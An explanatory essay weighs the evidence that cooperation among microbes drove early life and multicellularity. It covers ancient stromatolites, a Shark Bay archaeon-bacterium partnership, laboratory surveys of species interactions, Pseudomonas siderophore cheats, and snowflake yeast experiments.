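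Keyron Hickman-Lewis of London's Natural History Museum and his colleagues (2022) studied Dresser stromatolites that had weathered mostly to iron oxide and had no organic matter left. According to the Geological Society of America's press release *Earth's Oldest Stromatolites and the Search for Life on Mars*, they used X-rays to map details less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. They found uneven layers, holes left by gas from decaying matter, and upright pillars. They interpret the pillars as palisades, rows of microbes growing upwards, which are a common sign of organisms that live on light. Baumgartner and colleagues had thought this kind of evidence, the shape and structure of surface rocks, insufficient. But the drilled samples provide the missing chemical evidence, and together the two studies make a biological origin much more likely.

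The nearby Strelley Pool Formation is 3.43 billion years old and preserves a whole stromatolite reef. Abigail Allwood and her colleagues described the reef in 2006 and pointed out that its stromatolites' many shapes varied with their surroundings, as they do in later reefs that organisms built.

The evidence for older stromatolites is much weaker. In 2016 researchers proposed that cone-shaped structures in 3.7-billion-year-old rocks at Isua, Greenland, were stromatolites. Allwood and colleagues examined the structures in 2018 and concluded that they were ordinary layers deformed by pressure. The discoverers have defended their interpretation, but the structures are too disputed and the rock too deformed to justify dating the first known mats 200 million years earlier.

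### Who built them?

Cyanobacteria build most stromatolites today, but they may not have built the oldest ones. Oxygen became common in the air only about 2.4 billion years ago, more than a billion years after the Dresser mats formed. Cyanobacteria may have appeared well before oxygen became common, but nobody knows how long before. Other bacteria photosynthesise without releasing oxygen, because they use sulfide, hydrogen or dissolved iron where cyanobacteria use water. *Arsenic Accumulation in Microbial Biomass and the Interpretation of Signals* treats these bacteria as the likely builders of stromatolites before oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved. Either kind could have built the pillars in the Dresser rocks, since both grow towards light.

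The same paper gives a reason to be cautious in interpreting the chemistry of ancient mats. Some researchers look for arsenic in old organic matter as a sign of microbes that used arsenic for energy. The experimenters grew mats and cultures of photosynthetic microbes, killed some of them with heat, and added arsenic. Both the living and the dead material took up arsenic, so an ancient mat could have acquired its arsenic after it died. If geologists can't be sure how a mat's microbes got their energy, they can't be sure what the microbes exchanged either. The Dresser mats may not have had a layer of oxygen producers above a layer of oxygen breathers, in which case they also lacked the exchanges that take place between those layers in mats today.

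### Are the fossils evidence of cooperation?

The fossils show that many cells lived together and probably shared a matrix of slime. That is cooperation only if selection favoured a behaviour partly because it helped neighbouring cells. Secreting slime could have met this condition, because slime anchors a cell's neighbours and helps protect them from drying out and from ultraviolet light. A cell that secreted none could have had the same protection, which would have made it a cheat, meaning an organism or cell that uses what cooperators produce and contributes less than they do.

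But slime also protects the cell that makes it. Suppose a cell gives up 1 unit of reproduction to make slime that provides 3 units in total, shared equally among the cells close enough to use it. If the maker shares it with one other cell, it gets 1.5 units back, a net gain of 0.5. If ten cells share it, the maker gets back only 0.3, a net loss of 0.7, while the other nine gain 2.7 between them. By Hamilton's rule, slime-making then spreads only if the maker's relatedness to those nine is above 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26. A mat could grow in either case and leave much the same layers and filaments, and the rock doesn't show how much reproduction the cells gave up to make slime or how many cells shared it.

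Mats look like a good place for cooperation to evolve. Cells that divide without moving far have their own clones as neighbours, so relatedness can be close to 1. This is the best argument for Nowak and Highfield's view. However, neighbours in a mat also compete for light and space, and in some of the network models clustering doesn't save cooperators when those at the edge of a cluster compete only with the defectors next to them. Nobody can tell from a fossil which effect was stronger.

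Stromatolites may also not mark the beginning of the history of cooperation. Römling argues that life began on surfaces, because the earliest metabolism depended on minerals such as iron sulfide to speed up its reactions, and that free-floating cells evolved later, once cells could get what they needed from the water. If so, cells were living side by side before the oldest known stromatolites formed. Her argument rests on chemistry and the behavior of living microbes, and no fossil confirms it. On her account, cells could have crowded together simply because each needed the mineral, without helping each other.

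Nowak and Highfield's claim is therefore plausible but unproven. Better evidence would be fossils of organisms in which some cells had clearly stopped reproducing, as the nitrogen-fixing cells in some cyanobacterial filaments do.

### A partnership from Shark Bay

Living mats allow researchers to study the cells themselves. *An Asgard archaeon from a modern analog of ancient microbial mats* (Nobs, Johnson and colleagues, *Current Biology*, April 2026; preprint 2025) describes *Nerearchaeum marumarumayae*, an archaeon grown from mats in Hamelin Pool, part of Shark Bay. This archaeon belongs to the Asgard archaea, the closest known relatives of the complex cells that make up animals and plants. The researchers worked for about five years but never managed to grow it alone. It grew alongside a sulfate-reducing bacterium, *Stromatodesulfovibrio nilemahensis*.

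The researchers froze the cells and imaged them in three dimensions with an electron microscope. The images show thin tubes, built by the bacterium, running between the two species. They also show chains of small membrane-bound sacs attached to the archaeon by fibres, and tube-shaped and cage-shaped structures inside the archaeon.

The evidence for an exchange of food comes from DNA. The archaeon's genome has genes to produce hydrogen, acetate, formate and sulfite, and the bacterium's has genes to make amino acids and vitamins. Each could use some of what the other makes, but the images don't show any of these substances passing through the tubes. Shavit reports in *Newly discovered Asgard microbe could explain the origins of complex life* that the researchers don't know what the tubes are for. The tubes may be part of a feeding partnership, or one microbe may use them to inhibit the other.

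Hydrogen is the easiest part of the proposed exchange to explain. Microbes that ferment food often release hydrogen, and they get less energy from their food as it builds up around them. At 25 °C, each tenfold drop in hydrogen pressure raises the energy yield by about 5.7 kilojoules per mole of hydrogen produced. For example, some bacteria turn ethanol into acetate and two molecules of hydrogen. With hydrogen at one atmosphere and everything else at standard concentrations, this reaction would consume 9.6 kilojoules per mole of ethanol, so the bacteria could not live on it. At a hundredth of an atmosphere, it yields 13.2 kilojoules. A neighbour that eats the hydrogen can therefore allow them to grow where they would otherwise starve. Biologists call such a feeding partnership **syntrophy**.

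Microbes can share nutrients without cooperating in the strict sense. The archaeon in the Shark Bay study would release hydrogen as waste anyway, and the bacterium would eat it because it is food. ScienceAlert's *Strange Microbes Found in Shark Bay Could Reveal How Complex Life Began*, co-written by Brendan Burns, who helped lead the study, nevertheless concludes from evidence of nutrient sharing that the microbes cooperate.

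Amino acids and vitamins are more promising, because a cell uses energy to make them. But cells also leak these compounds and release them when they die. Researchers could feed the bacterium a rare form of nitrogen and see whether it turns up in the archaeon. If it did, they would still have to rule out leakage and show that selection favours the transfer.

### The origin of complex cells

Animals, plants and fungi consist of eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and, in nearly all cases, mitochondria. Most biologists think these cells arose around two billion years ago from a merger between an archaeon related to the Asgards and a bacterium. One proposal starts with an archaeon that produced hydrogen and a sulfate-reducing bacterium that consumed it. The Shark Bay pair resembles those partners, so Nobs and colleagues suggest it may reflect an early step towards eukaryotic cells.

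The University of Melbourne's *Researchers share how 'living fossils' in WA's Shark Bay reveal ancient microbial secrets* goes further and links the images to the interactions that produced mitochondria. But mitochondria descend from a different branch of bacteria, the alphaproteobacteria. If complex cells did begin with a sulfate reducer, the ancestor of mitochondria must have joined as a third partner. The Shark Bay archaeon is also a modern organism, whose lineage has been evolving for as long as the human lineage, even if its way of life is old.

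Other Asgards strengthen the case for an early partnership. *Asgard archaea*, a 2026 review, describes the first one grown in a laboratory, from deep-sea mud off Japan. It took 14 to 25 days to double and lived with microbes that consumed its hydrogen. According to *Extensive lateral gene transfer between proto‐eukaryotes and Heimdallarchaeia*, the first four Asgards in culture all lived in physical contact with partners. But most of these partners were methanogens, which are archaea. The Shark Bay bacterium is therefore unusual, and living with partners doesn't by itself explain a merger with a bacterium.

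How the archaeon acquired the bacterium may depend on whether it was already complex when they met. A cell with internal membranes might have swallowed a bacterium as a meal, while a simple cell would more probably have acquired one through long contact. Imachi, Nobu and colleagues (2026), in *Eukaryotes’ closest relatives are internally simple syntrophic peptidotrophic archaea*, grew two strains from the Asgard lineage closest to eukaryotes. Both depended on methanogens, and neither had lasting internal membranes. Cowing (2025), in *An Asgard Archaeon With Internal Membrane Compartments*, presents a preprint about another member of that lineage, from Shark Bay, which has many internal sacs in young cultures but looks much like other Asgards in older ones. The two results are compatible if the sacs come and go, but they don't show what the ancestor of complex cells looked like inside.

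Oxygen may also have helped keep the partners together. University of Texas at Austin's *A Break in a Longstanding Mystery about Origin of Complex Life* reports that some Asgards use or at least tolerate oxygen, and suggests that complex cells evolved where it was plentiful. Imachi and colleagues think there was little of it. One of their strains, HC1, has genes connected with oxygen use, but it could not grow in even a little oxygen unless oxygen-breathing microbes were present. They propose that the removal of oxygen helped form the first connection between the archaeon and the ancestor of mitochondria.

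A bacterium that breathes oxygen uses it up to meet its own needs, so an archaeon beside it would benefit as a by-product. The partnership could have begun this way, before either partner had evolved to help the other. That would weaken Nowak's claim that cooperation builds new levels of organisation. Selection for helping would have become much stronger after the merger, once the bacterium's descendants could survive only if their host did.

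## Do different species of microbe mostly help each other or compete?

The Shark Bay archaeon never grew without a partner, but a single pair is little evidence of how microbes of different species usually affect each other. To find out, other microbiologists have grown hundreds of pairs in the laboratory. In most of the places they have looked, pairs in which both species gain are rare. Their results agree fairly well when the studies count the same thing.

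### Growing species alone and together

The basic test needs three cultures. A researcher grows species A alone, species B alone, and both together in the same medium, then compares how well each has grown. Suppose A reaches 100 million cells alone and 150 million beside B, while B reaches 80 million alone and 60 million beside A. Then B has a positive effect on A, A has a negative effect on B, and the pair counts as +/−. There are six possible results:

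| Effects | Usual name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| +/+ | Mutualism | Both grow better together |
| +/0 | Commensalism | One grows better, the other grows the same |
| +/− | Exploitation | One grows better, the other worse |
| 0/0 | Neutral | Both grow the same |
| −/0 | Amensalism | One grows worse, the other grows the same |
| −/− | Competition | Both grow worse together |

Palmer and Foster (2022) reviewed the results of such tests in *Bacterial species rarely work together*. They call every +/+ pair cooperative, but some of these pairs may only be living on each other's waste, so the share of +/+ pairs probably overstates how often species cooperate in the evolutionary sense.

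Palmer and Foster expected mutualism to be rare. Kin selection doesn't explain help for another species, so the helper has to gain from it in some other way. Mutualism can also make a community unstable. If one partner declines, the other grows less well, which sets the first back further. Exploitation has the opposite effect, because an exploiter that depletes its victims then declines too, giving them a chance to recover.

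The counts mostly support this. Weiss and colleagues tested all 66 pairs of twelve species from the mouse gut and found no mutualism. In only one pair, one species benefited and the other was unaffected. The most common result was harm to one species and no effect on the other. In another survey, about 6% of pairs of human gut bacteria were mutualistic. The figure was about 2% for bacteria in the guts of nematode worms. Foster is not a neutral reviewer, since he and a colleague had argued in 2012, based on bacteria living in tree holes, that competition dominates. But other research groups produced these figures.

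### Why one survey found over 40%

Kehe, Ortiz and colleagues (2021), in *Positive interactions are common among culturable bacteria*, seemed to overturn this picture. They grew 20 species of soil bacteria, alone and in pairs, in tiny droplets with 40 different supplies of carbon, and measured 180,408 interactions. The 190 possible pairs and 40 carbon supplies gave 7,600 combinations, each measured about 24 times on average. They reported positive interactions in more than 40% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% in the tree-hole study.

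Palmer and Foster objected that these two figures count different things. The tree-hole figure covered only pairs in which both species gained. Kehe and colleagues counted any pair in which at least one species gained, even if the other lost. Only about 5% of their pairs were mutualisms, and MicroBites' *Positive news on the social life of bacteria* (2021), a summary of the study, puts exploitation at 22%. For every 100 pairs, the results were roughly:

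| Result | Pairs | Positive effects |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain | 5 | 10 |
| One gains, the other loses | 22 | 22 |
| One gains, the other is unaffected | 13 | 13 |
| Neither gains | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 45 |

A hundred pairs have 200 effects, one in each direction, so 45 positive effects are less than a quarter of them. In *Interactions between Culturable Bacteria Are Predicted by Individual Species’ Growth*, Nestor, Toledano and Friedman (2023) sorted the effects in the same data into positive and negative and found that about three quarters were negative. "Over 40% positive" and "three quarters negative" therefore both fairly describe the same experiment.

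The 5% of pairs in which both effects are positive is also about what chance would produce. If 22.5% of effects are positive and the two directions are unrelated, both will be positive in 0.225 × 0.225, or 5%, of pairs. This calculation is rough because it ignores differences between species and foods. But Nestor and colleagues found directly that one species' effect on another is only weakly related to the effect in return, scoring 0.16 on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (complete dependence). There is little sign here that species that help others tend to get help back.

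Kehe and colleagues describe the positive interactions in their abstract as mainly parasitism, but one-sided help can still determine which species live in a place. When a strain could not grow on a given food by itself, a strongly growing neighbour helped it in 85% of cases. MicroBites suggests that the neighbour may release enzymes that break down the food, or by-products that the other strain can eat. Nestor and colleagues also found that the better a species grows alone, the more its growth tends to suffer when other species are present.

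Laboratory surveys can miss both dependence and competition between microbes. They include only microbes that grow in a laboratory, and most environmental microbes never have. *High-density microdroplet cultivation reveals the essential role of microbial interactions* (2026) reports that roughly ten times as many microbes grew when pure cultures could influence one another. The surveys may therefore miss the species that depend most on others, though a species can depend on a neighbour without giving it anything. The surveys also mostly compare different species, so they largely miss the fiercest competition, which is between strains of the same species. Palmer and Foster point out that many bacterial toxins kill these rival strains.

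### When the environment changes the sign

A species has the most to gain from neighbours in an environment where it does badly alone. Piccardi, Vessman and Mitri (2019), in *Toxicity drives facilitation between 4 bacterial species*, grew four species in metalworking fluid, a factory liquid containing oils that bacteria can eat and biocides that kill them. When each species was grown alone for twelve days, only *Comamonas testosteroni* reliably survived and grew. *Agrobacterium tumefaciens* survived in some flasks, and the other two species died out. *Comamonas* helped all three of the others to survive and grow, and two of them helped it in return.

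Their explanation is that bacteria which break down the poisons also make the fluid safer for their neighbours. The species still compete for food. In a mathematical model of this situation, company helped a species that the poisons would otherwise kill. Once the species could survive alone, a neighbour was only a rival for food. Piccardi and colleagues then made life easier for the real bacteria in three ways:

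- They added amino acids to the fluid. *Comamonas* and *Agrobacterium* now grew well alone, and one of the two effects between them turned negative. The two weaker species still suffered from the poisons and still gained from company.
- They replaced the fluid with amino acids alone. Every effect became negative, except that the other three species helped *Microbacterium saperdae*, which couldn't grow there by itself.
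- They let *Comamonas* and *Agrobacterium* evolve separately in the fluid for ten weeks. *Agrobacterium* grew better alone, and *Comamonas*, which had helped its ancestor, now competed with it.

The four species might have evolved to help each other, since they had lived together before. To test this, Piccardi and colleagues paired *Comamonas* with six strains it had not lived with. Four of these survived only when *Comamonas* was present, and three of the six helped it in return. The new strains did about as well as the species that had lived with it, so the researchers concluded that the help was probably accidental. In that case it is a by-product benefit, even where both species gain.

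Changing the amount of one compound can be enough to turn competition between two species into help. Di Martino, Picot and Mitri (2024), in *Oxidative stress changes interactions between 2 bacterial species from competitive to facilitative*, grew *Comamonas* and *Agrobacterium* with different amounts of linoleic acid, a fatty acid. The two competed at low concentrations. At higher concentrations, the acid poisoned one of them, and the other species' presence helped it.

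The stress gradient hypothesis holds that harsh conditions favour help and mild ones favour competition. In *Functional and ecological drivers of bacterial interactions in glacier-fed stream biofilms*, Gonzalez Mateu, Peter and colleagues (2026) expected mostly positive interactions among bacteria from a glacier-fed Swiss stream because conditions there are harsh. But in 63% of the 242 pairs they could classify, one strain ended up with at least three quarters of the cells, which they counted as competition. This test differs from growing species alone and together, and its result depends on the cut-off. Coexistence rises from 37% of pairs to 50% if a strain needs four fifths of the cells to count as dominant.

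They also grew each strain in medium that another strain had already used. Growth was lower in 57% of cases and about the same in 30%. In the other 13% it was higher, even though the first strain had eaten some of the food, so the second was probably living partly on what the first had released. Perhaps the stream bacteria helped each other less than those in metalworking fluid because bacteria can remove a poison for their neighbours but can't warm the water. The laboratory growth medium may also have been less harsh than the stream.

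### Ten thousand simulated pairs

Nobody could test thousands of pairs in thousands of environments by hand. Solowiej-Wedderburn, Pentz and colleagues (2025), in *Competition and cooperation*, did it on a computer, with models that list the chemical reactions each bacterium's genes allow. If S records how much of each compound every reaction uses or makes, and v is the list of reaction rates, then

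S · v = c,

where c is the net change in each compound. Compounds inside the cell must balance, so their c is zero. Compounds outside can't disappear faster than the environment supplies them. Within these limits, the computer finds the reaction rates that give the fastest growth.

For a pair of species, A and B, the computer maximises A's growth on the condition that B grows no slower than it would alone, and then does the same for B. The environment counts as cooperative if both can grow faster than they would alone, and as competitive if at least one must grow more slowly.

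The researchers drew 10,000 random pairs from each of two collections of bacterial models: AGORA, which covers human gut bacteria, and CarveMe, which covers bacteria from many habitats. In a default environment that combined the compounds each bacterium's model needs to grow, only 2% of the AGORA pairs and 0% of the CarveMe pairs cooperated. The researchers then gave each pair the compounds it could not live without, plus 50 or 100 others picked at random. Across many such environments, 67% of the AGORA pairs and 87% of the CarveMe pairs could both compete and cooperate.

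In the simulations, cooperation was more common with 50 extra compounds than with 100. One possible reason is that the extra compounds can replace what neighbours provide. For example, a bacterium that can't make a certain vitamin depends on neighbours that can, but if the surroundings already supply that vitamin, those neighbours only compete with it for food. In the most common kind of cooperation, one partner needed the other to survive, while the other could live alone but grew faster with its partner.

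"Poorer" here means fewer kinds of compound. Halving the supply of each compound made little difference, but the researchers expect that even smaller supplies would increase competition.

The 67% and 87% don't measure the same thing as the 0 to 6% from real cultures, because they count every pair that had at least one cooperative and one competitive environment among all those sampled. More importantly, the models show what two metabolisms could do, and real cells may not do it. The models have no gene regulation, so they can't predict whether a cell would actually release the compound its neighbour needs. They also leave out evolution and any third species. Because one partner can never gain by slowing the other in these models, they can't produce exploitation, which is the most common form of positive interaction in Kehe's droplets.

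Adding more species can change how microbes affect each other. Palmer and Foster describe gut bacteria from fruit flies that often helped each other in pairs, but nearly all of these effects turned negative when researchers raised the number of species to a more natural level. In the metalworking fluid, by contrast, species grew better as their number rose from one to three or four, where the benefit levelled off.

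### Cross-feeding

In cross-feeding, one microbe eats compounds that another has made. This can start without cooperation. Cells leak amino acids, and a neighbour that loses the ability to make one of them can save energy by using what leaks out. If the neighbour also benefits the leaking cell, both gain. Selection is unlikely to favour cells that make extra amino acids for their partners until the benefit is mutual, because only then would a healthier partner give more back.

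Giri, Yousif and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalent emergence of reciprocity among cross-feeding bacteria*, tested how often that mutual gain appears between bacteria with no history together. They paired each of four mutant strains, which were unable to make either histidine or tryptophan, with 25 species that could. The mutant grew in 63 of the 100 pairings. In those 63, the donor also grew better 40% of the time, showed no difference 35% of the time, and grew worse 25% of the time. Both partners therefore gained in roughly a quarter of all the pairings.

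This is much higher than in the surveys, partly because of the design. The mutants couldn't grow alone, so any growth counted as a gain for them, and a donor counted as gaining if it grew just 2% better than alone. It's also unclear why the donors gained. When Giri and colleagues gave them liquid from the mutants' cultures with the cells removed, it never helped and usually did harm. Whatever the cause, neither partner could have evolved to help the other, because they had never met before.

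Whether cells stay put matters for the last step, from accidental benefit to what looks like deliberate investment. In *Pervasive Selection for Cooperative Cross-Feeding in Bacterial Communities*, Germerodt, Bohl and colleagues (2016) simulated strains of *Escherichia coli* on a grid. Some strains made extra amounts of one amino acid but needed another, while others took amino acids without supplying any. When amino acids spread slowly, complementary producers formed clusters that kept most of the benefit, and the takers lived around the edges. When amino acids spread freely, the clusters disappeared. Adding amino acids to the surroundings also nearly eliminated the clusters, because cells no longer needed one another. All the strains belonged to one species, but different species that trade nutrients should face the same problem of keeping the benefit among themselves.

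In their 2025 review *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes*, Bakkeren, Piskovsky and Foster still judged mutual help to be relatively rare in communities such as the human gut. They noted that much cross-feeding is microbes eating waste, or nutrients that spill from dead cells.

### Ancient mats

We can only infer how microbes in ancient mats interacted by studying living ones. Some conditions in a mat should have favoured mutual help. Slime holds neighbours in place and slows the spread of what they release. A microbe that used up a poison, as purple bacteria use up sulfide today, could have protected others, as *Comamonas* does in metalworking fluid. But if ancient mats held as many species as living ones do, microbes in the same layer would have competed for the same light and food. The bacteria from the glacier stream also came from a biofilm in a harsh place, and they mostly competed.

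In the mats that formed stromatolites, competition and one-sided feeding on leftovers were most likely common, and mutualism less so. Many of the mutualisms could have been accidental, so species that could not live without one another might still have cooperated little. Nowak and Highfield's case for stromatolites as an early stage of cooperation is therefore stronger for cells of the same species than for cells of different species.

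## How did colonies of cells become bodies?

Multicellular life has evolved at least 25 times, according to an estimate quoted by the Marine Biological Laboratory. Complex forms, which have stable, specialised cell types, are rarer. Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, count at least ten origins, one in animals and the others among plants, fungi, and red and brown algae. In each case, cells must have gained something by living together, and they then had to keep cooperating even though a cell that contributed less to the group could have divided more.

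### Why single cells gather

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell, one to two millimetres long, that lives in ponds. It anchors its narrow end to a leaf or twig. A ring of beating hairs, or cilia, around its wide mouth draws in water carrying bacteria and algae. *Stentor* cells often settle side by side. *Cooperative hydrodynamics accompany multicellular-like colonial organization in the unicellular ciliate Stentor* (Shekhar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether neighbours feed better than cells living alone.

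Researchers added plastic spheres about a thousandth of a millimetre wide to the water and filmed their movement to trace the currents. A single cell made two whirlpools beside its mouth, according to Emory University's *A New Clue to How Multicellular Life May Have Evolved* (2025). When two cells leaned together, their currents merged into one stronger flow that pulled in particles from farther away. The Marine Biological Laboratory reports that two neighbours can double the flow into their mouths, and that a faster current also catches prey that could escape a slower one.

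Both cells in a pair gained, but the one with the weaker current gained more because it could draw on its neighbour's stronger current. The cells also kept swaying apart and leaning towards another neighbour, which can even out the gains. Suppose, for example, that each cell gains half of its partner's solo current, and a colony has two strong cells with currents of 10 and two weak ones with currents of 4. In fixed pairs of one strong and one weak cell, the strong cell gains 2 and the weak one 5. If every cell spends equal time beside each of the other three, a strong cell gains 3 on average and a weak one 4. In the real colonies, swaying also raised the average current, which Guo, Shekhar and colleagues had reported at an earlier stage of the work in *Flow coupling and stochastic oscillations amplify feeding currents in Stentor colonies*.

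Shekhar told Emory that the stronger cells are "being taken advantage of, in a sense". But they still feed better than they would alone, so their weaker neighbours are not cheats in any harmful sense. The results also include no evidence that a cell moves more water than is worthwhile for its own feeding, so for now the extra food counts as a by-product benefit, not as cooperation.

*Stentor* is only a model of ancient colonies. It is a modern organism, and neither animals nor plants descend from it. Its colonies consist of genetically distinct cells, and they break up if someone bumps the table. They also seem to depend on plentiful food, since the cells separate and forage alone when it runs short. The researchers measured currents, which are indirect evidence of how much the cells eat and even less direct evidence of how many offspring they produce.

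Better feeding may not be why the ancestors of animals formed colonies. Choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals, are hundreds of times smaller than *Stentor* and feed with a single beating tail. Some form colonies. *Filter-feeding, near-field flows, and the morphologies of colonial choanoflagellates* (2016) modelled the water around them, found no feeding advantage for colonies over single cells, and suggests that size may have protected colonies from predators instead. Turuban (2025) points out in *Cooperative mixing through hydrodynamic interactions in Stylonychia lemnae* that most estimates of feeding rates assume a steady current in still water with food spread evenly through it. Neither result therefore settles whether colonies feed better in real ponds and seas.

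Experiments do support the idea about predators. Matthew Herron and colleagues (2019) grew a single-celled green alga with a predator that swallows single cells. Within about 750 generations, two of the five populations exposed to the predator had evolved many-celled clusters, while populations without the predator had not. A cell in a cluster is harder to swallow even if it does nothing for its neighbours, so this benefit doesn't require cooperation either.

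### Cheats among bacteria

Cooperation in the strict sense begins when cells use their own resources to make something that others can use. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people who have cystic fibrosis, needs iron, most of which is in insoluble compounds or held by its host. When iron is short, it releases **siderophores**, molecules that bind iron in a form the bacteria can absorb. Any neighbour with the right receptor can take up the iron, including mutants that make no siderophores.

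In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling used these bacteria to test how relatedness and competition affect cooperation. They first checked that the mutants were cheats. When iron was plentiful, the mutants outgrew the producers, so making siderophores slowed growth. When iron was scarce, cultures that contained producers grew denser than cultures without them, and mutants grew better beside producers than alone. The two types were easy to count because the main siderophore turns producers' colonies green, while the mutants' colonies are white.

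Each population in the experiment consisted of 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of producers and cheats. The researchers started every tube with a single clone to make relatedness high, or with two to make it low. They also varied whether tubes competed to supply the next founders. In some populations they pooled all the tubes after a day's growth and picked the founders from the mixture, so a tube that grew well supplied more of them. In others each tube supplied the same number. They ran four populations under each of the four combinations, for six rounds of about seven generations each.

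Some invented numbers show what to expect. Say a tube of producers yields 200 million cells, a tube of cheats 100 million, and a mixed tube 60 million producers and 90 million cheats. After one round, producers would make up these shares:

| | Tubes pooled | Equal number from each tube |
|---|---|---|
| **One clone per tube** | 67% | 50% |
| **Two clones per tube** | 40% | 40% |

Producers increase only when they have some tubes to themselves and those tubes can contribute more to the pool than the others. In the bottom row, pooling starts to help producers in later rounds, when some tubes happen to receive two producer clones.

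The real populations fitted this pattern. Producers increased significantly under one of the four combinations, cheats increased under two, and neither changed significantly under the fourth. High relatedness and pooling both favoured producers, and relatedness mattered less when tubes did not compete. Together these factors explained 94% of the variation in the producers' final share.

The biologist Steven Frank had worked out the theory behind this test. Let a be the fraction of competition that takes place within the group. If group members have relatedness r, a cell's competitors have an average relatedness of ar to it. Help spreads a gene only if the recipients are more closely related to the helper than its competitors are, so the relatedness that counts is

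(r − ar)/(1 − ar).

With r = 0.75, this value is 0.75 if none of the competition is local, 0.6 if half of it is, and zero if all of it is. Living among kin therefore does little for cooperation if kin are also the main rivals, a problem for crowded cells in a microbial mat.

Cooperation among these bacteria harms their hosts. Harrison, Browning and colleagues found that siderophore producers killed insects faster than the cheats did.

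### How cheats limit themselves

Cheats don't always take over. Baker's yeast can live on sucrose by releasing an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars outside the cell. Jeff Gore and colleagues (2009) found that a yeast cell captures only about 1% of the sugar it produces, and the rest diffuses away to other cells. But that 1% matters a great deal when sugar is scarce. Cheats, which don't make the enzyme, therefore did better when most cells made it, and producers did better when few did, so both persisted. This is the snowdrift game, in which a player is better off shovelling if nobody else will.

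Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007) used models to work out when to expect such a balance. They predicted that, under strong selection, cheats do relatively worse as they become common, provided that the population is divided into groups or that having more cooperators makes the whole population grow more. How much a cell loses by helping also depends on its surroundings. In *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008) gave bacteria different amounts of food. As the supply rose, cooperators became more common, both those that make siderophores and those that form biofilms.

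The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* shows how much damage cheats can do when cells rely on each other more heavily. It hunts in swarms that digest other microbes with shared enzymes. When food runs out, thousands of cells crawl together into a mound called a fruiting body. A small fraction turn into tough spores, and most of the others die, probably feeding those that survive. Muñoz-Dorado, Marcos-Torres and colleagues (2016) report in *Myxobacteria* that cheats in a fruiting body can cut the number of spores and even drive a population extinct.

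*Myxococcus* reduces this risk by sorting its partners. When cells touch, they fuse their outer membranes and swap material only with close kin, and they kill some strangers with toxins. This sorting has to work every time the cells gather. Growing a group from a single cell is a simpler way to make sure that it contains only kin.

### Starting from one cell

Nearly every animal begins as one fertilised egg. Suppose instead that N unrelated cells found a group and divide equally often. Two cells picked at random from the full-grown group have a 1/N chance of descending from the same founder, in which case their relatedness is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Average relatedness is therefore 1/N:

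| Founders | Average relatedness | Total benefit to the group that repays a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | more than 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | more than 10 |

The last column follows from Hamilton's rule if the benefit is spread evenly over the group. When founders contribute unequally, relatedness is the sum of their squared shares. If two founders' descendants make up 90% and 10% of the group, relatedness is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so a few unrelated cells lower it less than an equal split between two founders would.

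Starting from one cell also deals with cheats that arise later by mutation. If a body passes on a mixture of cells, a mutant cheat can enter the next generation alongside cooperators and exploit them again. But when the next body grows from a single cell, its cells either all inherit the mutation or all lack it, so the cheats have no cooperators to exploit.

Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011) tested this with slime moulds, amoebas that gather into a stalk topped with spores. When the researchers kept relatedness low by repeatedly mixing the cells, they saw the spread of mutants that could ruin stalk building. They estimated that such mutants could not spread in highly related groups, because new ones arise too rarely and gain too little within a group before it reproduces.

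Roberta Fisher, Charlie Cornwallis and Stuart West (2013) looked for the same effect across the tree of life. They compared species whose groups are always clonal, because cells stay together after dividing, with species whose groups may contain several clones, because separate cells gather. Clonal species were more likely to have become obligately multicellular, meaning that they can't complete their lives as single cells. They also had more cell types and more often had sterile cells. Their groups tended to be larger too, but this trend was weaker.

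A comparison of living species can't show that clonality came first in every lineage. Staying together after division may also help for mechanical reasons, such as firmer attachment. But experiments that directly changed relatedness in slime moulds and *Pseudomonas* agree with the comparison, which makes the genetic explanation hard to reject.

Clonality may not be needed for the very first groups. In Garcia and colleagues' model of sticky cells, unrelated cells evolved to form groups as long as some cells were left out. The researchers suggest that this could be a route to many-celled life in mixed populations. However, no known lineage that forms groups by gathering separate cells has produced anything as complex as a plant or an animal.

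### Evolving groups in the laboratory

William Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) evolved clonal groups from baker's yeast. Every day they let the cells settle briefly in a tube and kept only those that reached the bottom. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so within 60 days they dominated all ten populations. The clusters formed because mother and daughter cells stayed attached after division, not because separate cells came together. This produced branching shapes, which is why they are called "snowflake yeast".

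When a cluster of snowflake yeast grows too crowded, a branch breaks off and founds a new cluster. All the cells in that branch descend from the one at its base, so mutations soon end up in separate clusters. The yeast's shape gave it a version of single-cell founding from the beginning.

The experiment has continued for years, and Ozan Bozdag and colleagues (2023) reported the results after 600 rounds of selection. Populations that lived without oxygen had evolved clusters about 20,000 times larger than their ancestors', big enough to see without a microscope. Their cells had become longer and their branches had tangled together, which made the clusters thousands of times tougher. In populations that used oxygen, the clusters stayed much smaller, probably because oxygen reaches only the outer cells of a large cluster.

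Results from 2025 cover 1,000 days of the experiment. Kai Tong and colleagues found that the yeast had doubled its whole genome within the first 50 days and kept the extra copies, although yeast in other experiments usually loses them. Cells with doubled genomes are bigger and form bigger clusters. Nishant Narayanasamy and colleagues found that currents carry food to cells deep inside a large cluster. As the cells use up sugar, the liquid around them becomes lighter and rises, and fresh liquid flows in to replace it. These currents are about as fast as those that cilia drive in some animals, though the yeast has evolved no organ to produce them. Like the extra food in a *Stentor* colony, they appear to be a by-product of cells feeding themselves.

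Researchers selected snowflake yeast for sinking and got large, tough, clonal groups that reproduce, without having to select for cells that help each other. This result counts against the strongest form of Nowak's claim that cooperation builds new levels of organisation.

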